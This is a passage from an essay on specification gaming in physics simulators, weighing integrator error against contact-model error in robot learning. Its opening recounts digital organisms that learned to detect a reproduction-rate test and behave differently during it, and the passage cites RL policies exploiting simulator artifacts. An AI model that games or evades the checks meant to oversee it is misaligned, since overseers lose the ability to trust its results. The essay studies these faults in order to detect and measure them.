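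If a check affects the score, the optimizer may find a way to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction. His program tested each mutant separately and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When Ofria made the test conditions match the normal ones, the organisms evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so some passed. At least one check should therefore stay outside the optimization, as the round-trip test did when Sussman and Wisdom tuned the Orrery's time step.

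### How much of the problem is the integrator?

Many roboticists could reasonably object that integration error is a minor concern. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) treats the choice of numerical solver as one of several causes of differences between simulated and real robots, along with problems such as noisy sensors. Within the solver, it distinguishes the integrator and step size, which affect stability and energy, from the contact method, which affects impacts and friction. A perfect integrator would still give wrong results if the simulated floor were too slippery or the motors responded too quickly.

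The recent cases mostly support this objection. Lupu and colleagues stopped the jittering by adjusting the contacts. The seekers' box-riding came from a modelling choice, and the solar-panel search exploited a simulator of light. Zhou and colleagues traced the flying can to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection, which mishandled the small triangles that make up thin walls. With a smaller threshold, one policy's successes on five container tasks rose from 89 to 98 out of 100 trials, and the false ejections disappeared. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed. A symplectic integrator would not have prevented any of these faults. Sims's swimmers are still the clearest case of an optimizer exploiting the integrator itself, and a more accurate non-symplectic method was an adequate replacement for that integrator.

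Contact error and integration error are hard to separate completely, though. The time step determines how far a foot can sink into the floor before the program detects the contact, and Cheney's robots got their energy from that sinking. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists the time step, collision geometry, solver tolerance and constraint softness as the settings that determine which artifacts an optimizer can find. If Lupu and colleagues had rerun the jittering policies with a much shorter step, they would have learned whether the false motion came from the contact model or from the time integration. Softening the contacts could have fixed either fault, because a softer contact also changes more slowly from one step to the next.

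For walking robots, it therefore makes sense to check the contact model first. The integrator deserves more attention when there is little friction to absorb false energy, when the score rewards energy efficiency, or when the behaviour involves very fast vibrations. To measure how much the integrator contributes, researchers could train many policies with the same contact model but different integrators and time steps, then rescore all the winners with a very short step. Any extra loss in score among winners trained with coarser integrators would show how much their optimizers had gained from integration error.
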